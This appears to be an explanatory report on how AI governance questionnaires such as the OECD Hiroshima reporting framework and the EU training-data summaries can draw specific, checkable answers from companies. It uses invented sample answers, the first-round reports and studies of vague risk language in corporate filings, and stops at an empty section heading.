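# Designing AI governance questionnaires that get specific, checkable answers

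## What makes an answer specific, and what makes it checkable?

An AI governance questionnaire, also called a reporting template, is a fixed set of questions that an organisation answers about how it builds, tests and oversees its AI systems. Governments, international bodies, researchers and customers all send these forms to AI companies. They ask broadly similar questions about which harms the company worries about, how it looks for problems before a release, and who can call the release off. Outsiders can try out a chatbot, but they have to ask about most of this because it happens inside the company, for example in the meeting where staff approved the release.

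The usual complaint about answers to AI governance questionnaires is that they are too general to test. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first round of the best-known voluntary form and found that most answers were high-level and hard to verify. These are separate faults, and a company can fix either one without fixing the other.

### Who sends the forms, and why

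The voluntary form that Bogen and her co-authors reviewed came out of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. At their 2023 summit in Hiroshima, the G7 governments started the Hiroshima AI Process (the "HAIP" of the title), which led to a code of conduct listing eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. They then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, for a way to monitor who was applying the code, and the OECD wrote a questionnaire known as the Hiroshima framework. Version 1 opened in February 2025 with 39 questions, nearly all followed by an empty text box. Version 2.0 replaced it in May 2026 and relies much more on tick-boxes. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, organisations published 25 reports in 2025 and submitted another 31 under version 2.0 between June and September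 2026. Bogen and colleagues expect business customers to use the reports to compare suppliers, and researchers and policymakers to use them to see what good practice looks like. Filling in the form also helps companies by making them work out who is responsible for what.

Elsewhere, companies are legally required to answer. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots) on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content, using the European Commission's template. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest exercise their rights, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that fails to publish one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office has had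 the power to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026. It sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers whose models the Act classes as posing systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

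Researchers use questionnaires to grade companies publicly. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine AI companies on 37 indicators. Most of the evidence was already public. For the rest, the institute sent the companies a survey of 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies, and five companies returned it. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered that survey and whether it reported under the Hiroshima framework, so a company can earn credit for filling in either questionnaire.

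Customers ask suppliers about AI governance because they are about to spend money and may want to hold the supplier to its answers. Their purchasing forms are mostly private. The closest public equivalent is a questionnaire on AI management that the UK government put out for consultation. It was written for organisations to assess themselves, but a buyer could put the questions to a supplier almost unchanged. Most are multiple choice. For example, an organisation answers yes or no to whether it has a process for assessing how its AI might affect people's physical or psychological wellbeing. It also selects how often it reviews its methods for detecting unfairness, with "twice a year or more" as the top option.

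### Specific, checkable and true

An answer is specific when it gives particular systems, people, dates, quantities or procedures, in enough detail that another company could not paste it unchanged into its own form. It is checkable when someone other than its author could compare it with evidence. It is true when it matches what the company did. A reader can judge how specific an answer is from the text alone. To judge whether it is checkable, the reader also has to know what evidence exists and who has access to it. A reader who has only the form cannot tell whether the answer is true.

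Specificity and checkability are separate qualities, and an answer can have one without the other. Suppose a company writes that fourteen of its staff spent 600 hours in June trying to make a model misbehave. That is specific, but no outsider can check it because the timesheets are inside the company. Now suppose a company answers "yes" to the UK question about wellbeing. That isn't specific, since any company could give the same answer, but an auditor could check it in ten minutes by asking to see the process document.

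A checkable answer can be false. If a company writes that it publishes a safety report with every new model, a reader can go through the releases and may find one without a report. In a sense the questionnaire has then worked, because the company made a definite claim and the reader found that it was false.

Some answers are true but uninformative. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has a tick-box for internal red-teaming, in which a company's own staff deliberately attack a system to see how it fails. A company with a permanent team of forty and a company where two engineers once spent an afternoon on it can both truthfully tick the box, so the reader cannot tell them apart.

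Answers are often partly checkable. In the EU summary, a company must name the crawlers (programs that copy web pages) it used, give the period of collection, and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, with a shorter list for small firms. A website owner can look for the crawler's name in the site's server logs, which the AI company does not control. This lets the owner check whether and when the crawler visited, but not whether the company trained on what it copied. A site's absence from the list does not prove that the company lied, because the site may fall outside the top 10%.

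Whether an answer is checkable also depends on who is checking it. The AI Office can demand documents that a journalist will never see, so a regulator may be able to check an answer that the public cannot. The OECD may ask for supporting information that it does not publish, but under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff confirm only that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links open, without assessing the substance. For any answer, it is useful to identify the person or office that could show it to be false.

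*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a scheme for scoring the EU summaries separately on clarity, completeness, consistency, correctness, accessibility and comprehension, using 242 metrics. A company could in principle fill in every field in plain language and score well on clarity, completeness and consistency while the contents were wrong, which a single overall grade would hide.

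### Boilerplate and copied text

One quick way to spot vague answers is to look for wording that also appears elsewhere. Boilerplate is standard wording that many organisations share, such as "we take a risk-based approach" or "we comply with all applicable laws". Copied text is wording that an organisation takes from another source, usually its own website or policy documents. Text copied from the organisation's own earlier report is usually called sticky text.

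Repeated wording is not always a fault. Two companies that follow the same international standard ought to describe it in the same words, because a reader who found different words would reasonably wonder what the difference was. If a company tests its models this year exactly as it did last year, repeating last year's paragraph is accurate, and a paraphrase would suggest a change that never happened. The European Commission lets one training summary cover several models if the content of their summaries is identical. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies paste existing text into the Hiroshima form rather than give only a link, since a linked page can change or disappear. Tick-boxes produce identical answers by design, which is why anyone can count the ticks.

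Shared wording is a problem when companies' answers should differ. Companies differ in who runs their tests, how long the tests take and what they find, so identical answers on those points mean that somebody has left something out. Text reused from an earlier document is misleading when the practice has since changed. In both cases, a match with another document is a reason to read more closely, but it proves little by itself.

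### Four answers to one question

The opening section of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* (version 1) includes the item "Describe how your organization conducts testing". The rest of the sentence gives red-teaming as an example and the purpose of the testing, which is to decide whether a model or system is fit to move beyond development. Below are four answers from Brackwater AI, an invented company. Its model, staff, outside tester and all the figures are also invented.

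> Answer A (invented). Safety is at the heart of everything we do at Brackwater. We test our models rigorously and release them only when we are confident that they are ready.

> Answer B (an invented example of an answer copied from the company's policy page). Brackwater takes a risk-based approach to testing across the AI lifecycle. Our teams may use internal and external red-teaming, as appropriate, and relevant stakeholders review the results before deployment.

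> Answer C (invented). Before each release, our eleven-person red team spends about three weeks attacking the model on Gauntlet, our internal test platform. The team runs roughly 4,000 attack prompts in nine risk categories and scores each reply from 0 to 5. A model moves forward only if its average score in every category is below our internal threshold.

> Answer D (invented). We released our model Heron 3 on 18 March 2025. From 3 to 21 February Pellam Security, an outside firm that we paid, sent it 1,200 requests for help with cyberattacks. Heron 3 gave usable help with 31 of them (2.6%). This exceeded the 2% limit we had published on 13 January, so we held the release and retrained the model. In the week of 3 March Pellam repeated the same 1,200 requests and counted 9 failures (0.75%). Ines Falk, our head of model safety, approved the release on 14 March. Pellam's full report is Annex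 B of the Heron 3 system card, on our website.

Answer A would fit any company in the industry with only the name changed. It may well be true, since most companies test and most are confident when they release, but it is hard to think of anything a reader could find that would contradict it.

Each phrase in Answer B leaves out a fact, though the procedural language makes the answer sound better. "May use" leaves open whether the company did any red-teaming, "as appropriate" leaves open when, and "relevant stakeholders" could mean the board or a coworker. This vagueness is a bigger problem than the copying. If the policy page had specified who reviews the results and what they can block, pasting it in would have produced a decent answer.

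Answer C is the easiest of the four to overrate. It is specific, because no other company could have written it. But the team, the platform, the prompts and the scores are all internal to Brackwater, and the company does not disclose the threshold that determines the decision. An honest company and a dishonest one could submit the same paragraph, and a language model could write it in seconds. A regulator with the power to demand the records could test every figure, but a general reader has no way to check them and still has to decide whether to trust Brackwater.

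The evidence for Answer D is in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. A reader can compare the counts in the annex with those in the form, confirm that the 2% limit was public before testing began, and write to Pellam. The company also admits that the model failed the first time, which few companies would make up.

D still has weaknesses. Brackwater paid the tester. The second round reused requests the model had already been given, so some of the improvement may come from retraining on those cases. D covers only one model and one kind of harm, and a reader would learn more about the company's normal routine from C, if C is true. D could also be false, but unlike with C, someone outside the company could find out.

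### Why company filings are a useful parallel

The fifty-odd Hiroshima reports produced in under two years give little evidence of how companies write about their own risks, or of what gets them to write more precisely. Companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US federal regulator of the securities markets, provide much more.

A 10-K is the annual report that US public companies file with the SEC. It contains audited accounts, a description of the business, and a section on risk factors, where the company explains what could go wrong. Every company uses the same headings but chooses its own wording.

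SEC staff send a company a comment letter to ask it to explain, support or revise something in a filing. The company replies in writing, sometimes over several rounds, and the SEC later publishes the letters and replies.

Company filings are similar enough to AI questionnaires to be a useful comparison. In both, an organisation describes its own risks and controls under headings that someone else chose, usually with lawyers reading the draft, and the safest sentence is often the least informative. Thousands of companies file every year, and electronic filings go back to the 1990s, so researchers can compare a company's text with its competitors' and with its own from the year before. They have also developed formulas for measuring how generic a passage is. The comment letters add a public record of a vague statement, the question an official asked about it, and what the company wrote next,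 which AI reporting almost entirely lacks.

The parallel is limited because companies must file 10-Ks but can ignore the Hiroshima form. A false statement in a 10-K can also lead to an SEC enforcement case or a shareholder lawsuit, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the report. Under the Hiroshima framework, a company attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD's penalty for a false answer is removal from a web page that lists participants. The EU training summaries fall in between, since they are compulsory and backed by fines. Liability discourages lying, but it also gives lawyers a motive to warn of every conceivable risk in general terms. Methods for measuring vague text should therefore transfer fairly well, because they analyze the wording. Findings about what makes companies more specific need more caution,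 because the pressure behind them is largely legal.

Filings are also written for investors. A company has to disclose what could matter to someone deciding whether to buy or sell its shares, so it may not have to disclose a danger to the public that doesn't affect its finances. Investors have money at stake, so they and their analysts have a reason to read closely. Bogen and colleagues found no such regular readers for the Hiroshima reports, and companies filling in version 1 were unsure whom they were writing for.

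## How specific have companies' answers about AI been so far?

Companies' answers about AI have mostly been general, with a few checkable facts in the longer reports. The first round of the Hiroshima framework is the most direct evidence of this, because every participant answered the same questions in public. Two much larger studies, of American and British company filings, show what companies write when they are legally required to describe their risks but aren't asked a set question about AI.

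### The first round of Hiroshima reports

Version 1 had 39 questions in seven sections, which covered how an organisation finds risks, how it manages them, what it publishes about its models, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it marks AI-generated content, what safety research it supports, and what it does for wider society. Answers could be any length. The first reports appeared in April 2025 and more followed over time, so published counts depend on the date. Bogen and colleagues found 24 reports by late November 2025, one fewer than the OECD's final count.

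Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese and seven were American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, but the group also included a South Korean preparatory school and three firms with fewer than ten staff. Bogen and colleagues list the length of every report in an appendix, from 9 pages for a German consultancy called Data Privacy and AI to 60 for Microsoft. Half had 17 pages or fewer, which leaves less than half a page for each question.

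All of these organisations volunteered, so they were probably more willing to describe their practices than the companies that did not take part. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped the OECD develop the form had sent in a report. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists Meta and Mistral AI among those 17, but neither is among the 24.

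Bogen and her co-authors read all 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed people who had designed the form or who build or use AI systems. Researchers were the largest group in the survey, and about half of the respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. The survey is therefore better evidence of how few people know the reports than of the reports' quality, and the findings on quality come mainly from reading the reports.

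The reports differ in what they describe. Thirteen organisations wrote about company-wide practice, ten mixed company policy with documentation of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as deployers, meaning organisations that use AI. Two companies can therefore answer the same question truthfully while describing different things. Even an accurate company-wide answer can leave the reader unsure whether the company applied its usual procedure to a particular model.

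About a third of the reports relied heavily on links. Some organisations wrote an answer and added a link for more detail, while others gave a link and no real answer. Large firms, which have more published documents, relied on links most. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the companies under the closest scrutiny, which could say the most, may end up giving less detail in the form and sending readers to documents they control. Smaller developers often wrote in detail about testing, where they had technical strengths, but little about who was in charge.

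Companies gave few figures. They described their red-teaming but rarely reported an error rate or a benchmark score. On privacy, they tended to say they had policies without explaining, for example, how they disguise personal details in training data. Most also did not separate what they were already doing from what they were planning or trying out. This makes answers much harder to check, because a company whose practice turns out not to exist can reply that it was describing a plan.

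Bogen and colleagues counted scopes, perspectives and links, but they judged that most answers were high-level by reading them rather than scoring them. "Most" could therefore mean 60% of answers or 95%. The reports are public, so anyone can compare a few answers directly.

### Three answers about testing

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all have reports dated 15 April 2025. All three companies do a lot of testing, so it is useful to compare their answers to the question that the invented company Brackwater answered earlier, on how an organisation tests whether a model is fit to leave development.

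In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), one answer is a single sentence referring the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub on its website. Anthropic answered most of the other questions in the same way. These answers contain nothing to compare with another company's, though the Hub may contain everything a reader wants. When Anthropic did write an answer in the form, it was sometimes quite definite. Under a later question, it states that it publishes a system card or an addendum with each model release, which outsiders can check.

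OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has five paragraphs on testing. They open with "rigorous red-teaming processes", a phrase any company could use. The third paragraph is much better. OpenAI writes that before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 external red teamers, who came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them and had access to versions of the model for several months. OpenAI links to the system card, and the testers know whether they took part, so there is evidence beyond the company's word. OpenAI also names two outside testing organisations, METR and Apollo, and links to a document with their findings on another model. The last paragraph returns to language like that of Brackwater's Answer B, saying that assessments "may also be carried out periodically".

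The GPT-4o figures describe how much effort OpenAI put into testing, not what the testers found. They also cover only one example, so a reader cannot tell whether a hundred outside testers is normal for the company or the most it has ever used.

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also has five paragraphs on testing, and the most useful part explains who does it. A central AI Red Team, independent of the product teams, attacks the models and products that Microsoft classes as high risk. Product teams generally red-team everything else themselves, and Microsoft reviews their work before launch. That answers the question more directly than OpenAI's headcount, but Microsoft doesn't say how many products it classes as high risk or whether any of them failed. Apart from dates, the only figures are about PyRIT, a public testing tool from Microsoft. It had over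 2,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and developers had copied it more than 200 times. Anyone could have checked those numbers, but they are irrelevant to whether a model was fit for release.

The extra length of Microsoft's report does not always add information. The published version of its first answer has the same paragraph twice in a row, so it seems that nobody proofread it closely.

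None of the three companies gives a test result in its answer to this question, or says what result would have stopped a release. OpenAI and Microsoft do describe such rules in their answers to the form's opening question, on how they classify risks. OpenAI writes that a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. Microsoft writes that it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Neither company gives an example there of applying its rule, so the reader cannot tell whether the rule has ever changed a decision.

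The form's one yes-or-no question was whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. All three companies answered yes. These answers are the easiest in the reports to compare, but a customer can learn almost nothing from them about how the companies differ.

### What the people who wrote the answers said

In April and May 2025, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, three academics at Japanese universities, interviewed representatives of 11 of the first 19 participating companies about what filling in the form had been like. They spent 30 to 45 minutes with each company. Most of the interviewees had drafted the answers themselves. The interviewees spoke as individuals, and the researchers promised them anonymity.

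Many companies told Ema and colleagues that they did not know what some questions were meant to find out or how much detail to give. Some were unsure whether the OECD wanted answers about particular models or the whole company. Others both built AI and used AI from elsewhere, and did not know which role to write about. Confusion, as well as deliberate choices about what to disclose, therefore probably contributed to the split that Bogen and colleagues found between company-wide and mixed reports.

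Interviewees who had read other companies' reports noticed that the level of detail varied a lot, and some suggested a word or page limit. Others liked the loose wording because it left room for newer developments such as AI agents. To prepare their reports, some companies mostly rearranged information they had already published, while others had to collect new data from several departments. Ema and colleagues add that common words such as "safety", "quality" and "transparency" often meant different things in different reports, so two companies could use the same word for different practices.

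The interviews covered seven Japanese and four American companies, all large. Eight other organisations that had submitted reports were not interviewed, including Anthropic and all five small and medium-sized ones. A ten-person firm with no policy staff may well have found the form harder than Google did. Interviewees also had some incentive to blame the questions for weaknesses in their own answers. Still, companies that had little contact with one another about the form reported the same doubts about scope and detail, and the published reports vary in the way one would expect from those doubts.

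### The OECD's more favourable reading

In September 2025 the OECD published its own analysis of the 20 reports it had by then, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025). The press release, whose headline theme was growing transparency, said leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure (OECD, 2025). It added that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, and that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices. The release also said that watermarks and similar tools for showing where content came from remained limited outside some large firms.

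The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a blog post whose authors write in their own names, draws ten findings from the same 20 reports and interprets them as "a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency". The authors concede that comparability between reports is sometimes limited. Hersey (2025) puts more weight on this point in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a trade-press article about the OECD analysis. He reports wide variation between the companies, which he attributes partly to the unstructured form.

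The OECD's conclusions differ from those of Bogen and colleagues largely because they looked for different things. The OECD's staff compiled the practices that companies described into a useful catalogue, especially for a company that wants to know what its peers do. Bogen and colleagues asked whether a reader could verify the descriptions. A company's report can add several practices to the OECD's catalogue without giving an outsider anything to test.

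The favourable reading is weaker where it treats a company's description of a practice as evidence of the practice. The OECD did not verify the substance of the first-round reports, and larger firms may appear to have more advanced practices partly because they have more people to write about them. Words such as "increasingly" and "growing" also need some caution. There were no earlier reports to compare, so any trend comes from what companies said about their own past.

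The OECD set a cut-off of 1 September 2026 for its next review, after version 2.0 had replaced the old form. Any difference in detail between the two reviews will partly reflect the move to tick-boxes, so it can't all be put down to companies becoming more or less open.

### AI risk in company filings

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 10-K annual reports from over 7,000 US public companies, covering 2020 to 2024, for words such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% to over 43% over those years. The mentions were short, averaging 2.7 different sentences per company in 2024. Of all the companies, 26% named AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business.

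The researchers read the 2024 filings of 50 companies. Ten were the largest US technology firms, 20 were chosen at random, and 20 had just begun to mention AI as a risk but left it out of their business descriptions. The researchers removed headings and vague mentions such as "we use AI", which left 444 sentences. Two researchers separately labelled each sentence as about legal, competitive, reputational or societal risk. They agreed on between 82% and 95.5% of sentences, depending on the label, and then discussed and settled their disagreements.

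Legal and competitive risks were the most common. The sample contained nothing on AI's environmental harms, on workers losing their jobs to it, or on dangerous capabilities. Large technology firms often attributed societal risks to other people misusing their products.

The labels record a sentence's topic, and a sentence that is clearly about legal risk can still contain no specific information. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call many disclosures generic, but this is an impression from their reading, and they acknowledge that they had no systematic way to measure boilerplate. They quote Meta's warning that there is "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products" as an example of general language. One of their more concrete examples comes from Cognizant, an IT services company, which warns that testing new AI for security, accuracy and bias can be complex and costly and could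 reduce its profits. This is more specific than Meta's warning, but Cognizant names no system and gives no amount, and a competitor could use the same sentence in its own filing.

Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, tried to measure how specific the disclosures are. They collected 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies and had a language model rate each passage about AI on a three-level scale. A boilerplate passage, such as a remark that AI is evolving quickly and may affect the business, could appear unchanged in any report. A moderate passage identifies an area of risk, such as regulation, but does not explain how the harm would occur or what the company is doing about it. A substantive passage describes a specific mechanism and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Their example is a company that has set aside £5 million to bring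 three high-risk systems into line with the EU AI Act by a stated date.

| Year of publication | Annual reports | Mention AI as a risk | Substantive on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,007 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 1,328 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 1,853 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 1,905 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 1,828 | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 1,561 | 41.2% | 4.3% |

In 2025, 643 reports mentioned AI as a risk. Of these, 67 were rated substantive, the top rating, 79% were moderate, and about 11% were boilerplate. The substantive share has stayed near 10% since 2023, while the number of reports that mention AI risk has more than tripled.

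Jaworski and Sutton conclude that pure boilerplate is rare, which seems to contradict the American study. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define boilerplate. Their example of a moderate passage is a warning that AI regulation may affect the company's compliance obligations, which almost any company could print. If moderate passages count as generic, about nine in ten of the British reports that mention AI risk are generic too.

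The 4.3% is a rough figure. Each report receives the rating that most of its passages have, so a report with one detailed passage among several ordinary ones counts as moderate. The share of reports with at least one substantive passage must be somewhat higher. One person checked the model's work on 474 passages, but only for the type of mention and the category of risk, and Jaworski and Sutton call the line between moderate and substantive subjective. Even so, the rating errors would have to be very large, and nearly all in one direction, to close a gap between 41% and 4%.

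### Has a legal duty produced more detail?

The US 10-K and the UK annual report are both compulsory, and in both countries companies have added mentions of AI risk much faster than they have added detail. This is some evidence that making a report compulsory is not enough to get specific answers. But the law only requires companies to describe their main risks in these reports, while an AI questionnaire can include questions about who tested a model and what they found.

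Jaworski and Sutton also compare companies under stricter and looser rules. In 2025, 57.8% of reports from companies on the London Stock Exchange's Main Market mentioned AI as a risk, against 6.4% on AIM, its market for smaller companies. AIM companies have to describe their principal risks too, but most of the exchange's other governance rules do not apply to them. The gap may come from the rules or from company size, and the figures measure only whether a report mentions AI risk, not how well the company describes it.

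Companies have been reporting on cybersecurity for longer than on AI. Studies reviewed by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that companies wrote more about cyber risks after the SEC issued guidance, but researchers still disagree on whether the disclosures got better. In 2023 the SEC adopted rules that require companies to report how they govern and manage these risks.

The compulsory summaries of AI training data are closer to a questionnaire, because the law requires companies to answer and specifies what the answer should contain. A company can hardly complete the EU template's fields on crawlers and scraped domains in the general terms found in many of the Hiroshima reports. California's training data transparency law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to provide a "high-level summary" of their datasets and lets them give the number of data points as a range. A developer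 could therefore comply with both laws while giving far more specific answers in the EU than in California about the same data.

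## Why do companies give vague or copied answers?

Companies give vague answers for several reasons, and a better form can address only some of them. Rewriting a question can help if the company did not understand it, but will help much less if the company's lawyers fear a lawsuit or the company never did what the question is about. Most of the evidence comes from US company filings, and it is most complete on legal risk.

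### Legal risk

In the US, an investor who loses money after a company makes a misleading statement can sue the company. Among other things, the investor must show that the statement was material, meaning a reasonable person would have considered it important in deciding whether to buy or sell shares. Courts call statements too general for anyone to rely on "puffery", and puffery cannot support a claim.

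Vague statements can protect a company in court, as they did in *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states. Cigna, a health insurer, had bought a company that sold plans under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. In its 10-K (annual report) for 2013, Cigna wrote that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements", and in a separate code of ethics it stressed integrity. From April 2014 to December 2015 the Medicare regulator sent Cigna more than 75 notices about compliance failures, and in January 2016 it stopped the company from enrolling Medicare customers. The share price fell and investors sued. They lost because the judges thought no reasonable investor would read Cigna's statements as a promise that it was obeying the rules.

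The judges contrasted Cigna with JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar manufacturer. In an earlier case, they had let investors' claims against JinkoSolar go ahead. JinkoSolar had told investors about its pollution-control equipment, its environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day, and its record of no penalties up to the end of 2009. Among the invented Brackwater answers, B is close to Cigna's wording and D is close to JinkoSolar's, so a lawyer who had read both cases would prefer B.

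Dorsey & Whitney (2019), a law firm, wrote that the Cigna ruling had in effect given companies guidance on how to describe their compliance policies. Pomerantz, a firm that represents investors, points out in *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud* that lower courts have still allowed some fraud claims over such statements, including one against Signet Jewelers over its codes of conduct and ethics. The judges in the Cigna case examined the company's pamphlet even though it was not an SEC filing, so a listed company's lawyers have reason to read an answer on an AI questionnaire almost as carefully as a 10-K.

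Lawyers can also protect a company by turning a fact into an opinion. "We believe our testing is adequate" is harder to disprove than "our model passed every test" because it describes a state of mind. In the leading case, the pharmacy company Omnicare had said in a share-offering document that it believed its contracts were lawful. An appeals court let investors sue on the basis that this opinion was wrong, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that an opinion does not become a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be incorrect (Los Angeles Times, 2015).

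Phrasing a claim as an opinion does not fully protect a company. *Fact, Opinion, and the Function of Securities Law* (Badawi and Baker, 2026) lists three ways a company can still be liable after *Omnicare*: it does not hold the opinion, the opinion contains a false fact, or the company leaves out important facts about what it knew or investigated. The ABA Journal's *Misleading corporate statements of opinion can be basis for investor suits* quotes Justice Elena Kagan as saying that if the real facts are otherwise and the company does not provide them, "the opinion statement will mislead its audience". So "we believe our model is safe" could be a problem for a company that had never tested the model.

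A 1995 US law gives companies a "safe harbour" for forecasts. A company is not liable to investors for a forecast if it labels it as one and adds what the U.S. Code calls "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. In principle, this favours specific warnings. In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), the Second Circuit found American Express's warnings too vague to qualify. According to the National Law Review, the judges wanted company-specific warnings based on a realistic description of the company's circumstances. American Express still won, because the safe harbour also covers a forecast when investors cannot show that the company knew it was false, and these investors had not alleged facts that would show it.

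Bogen and colleagues noticed that most Hiroshima reports mix plans with current practice. Doing so may give a listed US company a legal advantage, since the safe harbour can cover plans.

### Do courts and regulators penalise vague text?

Badawi and Baker trained a language model to sort sentences into facts and opinions, and counted warnings with "may" or "could" as opinions because courts generally treat them that way. Across 17,276 annual reports from 2007 to 2021, the factual share of the average risk section fell from about 56% to 48%, while the section grew from about 4,500 words to 16,000.

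In the same study, when a company's risk section became more factual than the year before by a fairly large amount (one standard deviation), its shares did about 0.4 percentage points better over the next twenty trading days, and its chance of facing a shareholder lawsuit within two years was about half a percentage point higher. The added facts may not have caused the lawsuits, since a company might add them because something is already going wrong. Still, a company that answers an AI questionnaire precisely takes on some of the same legal risk, probably without the gain in share price, because few investors read the answers.

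Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, studied how judges and SEC staff react to the text of companies' risk warnings. The figures here come from their 2018 working paper. They found 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015 in which a judge ruled on whether a company's warnings were good enough for the safe harbour. They measured length by counting words, and specificity by counting names, places, dates and amounts.

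Official guidance tells companies to be brief and specific, but the judges were less likely to fault long, vague warnings. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile for length was associated with a 7.6% lower probability of an adverse ruling, and the same move for vagueness with a 13.7% lower probability. The judges' most common reason for faulting a warning was that it left out an important risk, which a general warning is less likely to do. One judge noted in Motorola's favour that its risk factors ran to more than eight pages.

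SEC staff reacted instead to whether the text resembled that of other companies in the industry. Cazier and colleagues studied 33,725 annual observations of companies. SEC staff had sent a comment letter about risk factors in 1,607 of them, about one in 21. Companies that used more of their industry's standard phrases were less likely to get a letter, but the difference was small, about 0.5%. The length of the text made no difference, and neither did phrases common to companies in every industry. A plausible explanation is that SEC staff specialise by industry and come to regard its usual text as normal.

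Copying can therefore be a sensible precaution, and accounting firms help with it. A director at one of the four largest firms told the researchers that his firm keeps a database of SEC comments and clients' risk factors, which it uses to estimate how likely a client is to receive a comment letter.

Cazier and colleagues warn that the relationship may not be causal, since companies with generic warnings may write better ones in ways the study did not measure. McClane (2019), in *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking*, studied 2,751 companies selling shares to the public for the first time and found evidence that points the other way. In some sections of the sale document, 10% more boilerplate was associated with a 1.5% to 4% higher probability of a lawsuit over the sale. Both findings could be right, because a general warning might help a company defend a lawsuit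 without preventing one. So it isn't clear that vague text is legally safer overall.

Lawyers' beliefs about legal risk may matter more than the actual risk. Deeken, a securities lawyer, writes that some of his colleagues feel a need to practise "preventative medicine" by adding too many risk factors.

A better questionnaire can't change securities fraud law. Penalizing only false answers could make companies' answers vaguer, since a sufficiently vague answer can't be shown to be false. To push companies towards precise answers, the law would also need penalties for vague or missing ones.

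### Questions that do not apply

Some companies write boilerplate because they have little to say. In 2005, the SEC began requiring risk factors in annual reports. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) compares how different companies responded, using 75,991 annual reports from 1996 to 2013. It measures risk by how much a company's share price moved from day to day.

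The riskiest fifth of companies already wrote a lot about risk, so they added relatively little, while the least risky fifth added a great deal. The least risky companies also used more boilerplate, repeated more text from their own previous reports, and gave fewer figures than the riskiest. New rules on internal controls, the checks that keep a company's accounts accurate, had a similar effect on companies with few problems in that area.

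The exception was a rule about estimating the current value of assets. Companies with many intangible assets, such as patents and brands, expanded their text more than twice as much as companies with few, and neither group's text was consistently more generic. Dyer and colleagues think companies had more freedom under this rule to leave out unimportant information. They suggest that regulators could set firm cut-offs so that companies with little at stake need not report.

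Share-price movement is a crude measure of how much a company has to say about its risks, and the study doesn't prove what causes the pattern it found. But the pattern fits what one would expect when a company has to write something under a heading that hardly applies to it.

Sending every company the same AI questions will probably lead to vague answers. Microsoft and a South Korean preparatory school received the same 39 questions on the first Hiroshima form. A school that only uses other people's AI can say little about testing models before release, so it is likely to answer with a polite, general paragraph. A reader may then think the school is evading the question, when the question doesn't apply to it.

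A better form can largely fix this. It can begin with a few factual questions, such as whether the organisation trains its own models, and the answers can determine which questions come next. The EU's AI Office similarly put its additional questions only to providers of models with systemic risk. The form can also allow "does not apply", with a short reason. Some companies will claim that awkward questions do not apply to them, so the reason should be something an outsider could check, such as "we have never released a model".

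### Secrecy, approval and several audiences

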